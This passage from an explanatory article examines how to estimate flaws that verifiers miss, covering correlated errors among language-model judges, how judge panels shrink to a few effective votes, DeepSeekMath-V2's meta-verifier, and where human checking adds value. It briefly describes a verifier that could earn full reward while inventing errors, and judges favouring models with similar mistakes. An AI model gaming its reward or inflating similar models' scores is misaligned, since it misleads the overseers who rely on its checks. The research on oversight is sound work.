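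The same problem arises with human inspectors. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compared capture-recapture estimates with the known number of defects in documents that people had inspected. The estimates were generally too low, and no method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, though with three inspectors its estimates were still typically 27% too low.

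False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. If 10 of the second verifier's 30 alarms in the example were false and the other 20 were on both lists, the estimate should have been 40, not 60. Somebody therefore has to confirm the alarms before counting them, and it is then safest to read the result as a rough minimum.

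*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends a related estimate, the Good–Turing method, for the chance that the next random input to a program will reveal a new behaviour. In its simplest form, the method divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 behaviours have appeared exactly once, the chance is about 20 in a million. The estimate covers only behaviours that the fuzzer can distinguish, so it leaves out silent errors.

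### Why different models miss the same flaws

Using models from different companies helps avoid shared blind spots. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, while pooling different models raised the total from 71 to 91. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

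Models also share more mistakes than their accuracy would predict. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with a score they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28, where 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. CAPA itself uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how sure the models are.

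Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because better models resembled the judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). The bias extends beyond a judge's own answers to those of any model that makes similar mistakes.

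Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, even among models from different companies. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% expected by chance). Errors in the answer keys might explain part of this, because two accurate models that agreed on the right answer would both be marked wrong.

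Kish's formula also shows how little a large panel can add when its judges' errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time.

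*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a similar figure for judges of chatbot answers, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random training seed did not remove the shared errors.

These correlations may arise partly because some questions are hard for everyone, so even independent models tend to fail on the same ones. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards, allowing for difficulty, and the excess correlation mostly disappeared or even became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers, so a blind spot that all the models share would look like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they saw almost no apparent correlation, but it appeared as they added models from other companies. Kohli instead measured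 difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question. In the main test, difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 14% when the questions were divided more finely.

When someone relies on two verifiers, a flaw that both miss does the same harm whatever the cause. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures shared misses directly, as the chance that both models fail given that at least one does. In Song's data, that chance is 65 out of 115, or 57%, compared with 43% if the misses were independent. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If a flaw is hard for everyone, more effort may help, but if only language models miss it, a person or a conventional program might catch it easily.

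### A verifier for the verifier

Another approach is to train a second model to check the errors that the first one reports. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with a verifier that listed the errors in a proof and gave the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward in training was 1 minus the difference between its score and an expert's, so it could get full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if it had invented the errors.

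To close it, mathematicians rated how accurate the verifier's analyses were, and the team trained a "meta-verifier" to do the same. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the team had trained the verifier to earn high ones, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

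Checking a reported error is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether the reported errors are real. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a real error, the proof is labelled "correct". Unclear cases are sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgments.

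The meta-verifier can remove false alarms, but it has nothing to check when the verifier reports no error. Running the verifier repeatedly helps with errors it sometimes catches. If each run has an independent 10% chance of catching an error, 64 runs will catch it at least once 99.9% of the time. But an error the verifier can never catch will get through all 64 runs. The flawed proof then gets the label "correct" and goes into the training data, which could strengthen the blind spot.

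### Where the checking stops

Any chain of verifiers has to end in something that people have a separate reason to trust. A third model could check the meta-verifier, and a fourth could check the third, but each added model would also need checking.

In formal mathematics, the chain of checks can end at the small kernel of a proof checker, though people still have to judge whether the formal theorem matches what they meant.

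Elsewhere, the checking can end in a real-world outcome, such as a program that crashes, a biopsy result or a customer who says they never made the call. A model's misconceptions don't affect these outcomes, but many flaws have no outcome that anyone would notice.

Otherwise, people usually end up checking a sample, which has to include outputs the verifier did not flag if it is to reveal blind spots. In the bank's first example, the detector leaves 9,410 recordings unflagged, 5 of them fake. A random sample of 300 of these has only a 15% chance of including even one fake. If all 300 were genuine, the 3/n rule would still allow for up to 1% of the unflagged recordings, or 94, being fake. The bank could start with the recordings that scored just below the threshold, but this would miss fakes that score far below it. Either way, the bank would have to call the customers rather than just listen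 to the recordings again.

The people who check the sample need testing too. In *One note in three* (2026), models searched for errors in medical notes written by AI, and two people checked some of the errors they reported. The researchers mixed in 13 reported errors that a panel of models had already rejected, and the two people accepted all 13. They may have been accepting whatever was on the list, or the panel may have been wrong to reject those items. Including reported errors known to be false would have distinguished these explanations.

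### What weaker human judges still add

A judge who is worse on average can still catch what a better one misses. Suppose a detector misses 5 of 100 fakes. A second detector with the same blind spots would miss all five too, but a person who catches only 40% of fakes, and whose errors are unrelated to the detector's, would catch about two of them.

Some evidence suggests that people's mistakes overlap less than models' do. On Kohli's questions, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models by the same measure. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that language models asked for the limitations of research papers tended to name the same ones, while experts named different, complementary ones.

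*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine attempts by people and models to pick out relevant research for a review. Of the 316 relevant records, seven were found in only one attempt, always one made by people. One reviewer working alone found six of the seven. The comparison may favour people, though, because a record counted as relevant only if at least one of four particular attempts had selected it, which excluded anything found only by the other five.

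Having people recheck everything is rarely practical. If people listened to the bank's 9,410 unflagged recordings and did as well as players of the 2026 listening game, they would catch three or four of the five fakes but also raise nearly 3,400 false alarms.

People can do more by finding whole classes of flaws that a verifier misses. Listeners easily heard the flaws in fake speech from the ASVspoof systems A13 and A17, which the baseline detectors often missed. A few hundred ratings of known fakes, sorted by generator, are enough to reveal such a pattern, and developers can then train the detector on speech of that kind. People also have to come up with the tests, such as examining the silence at the start of a recording or deleting a sentence from a paper instead of changing it.
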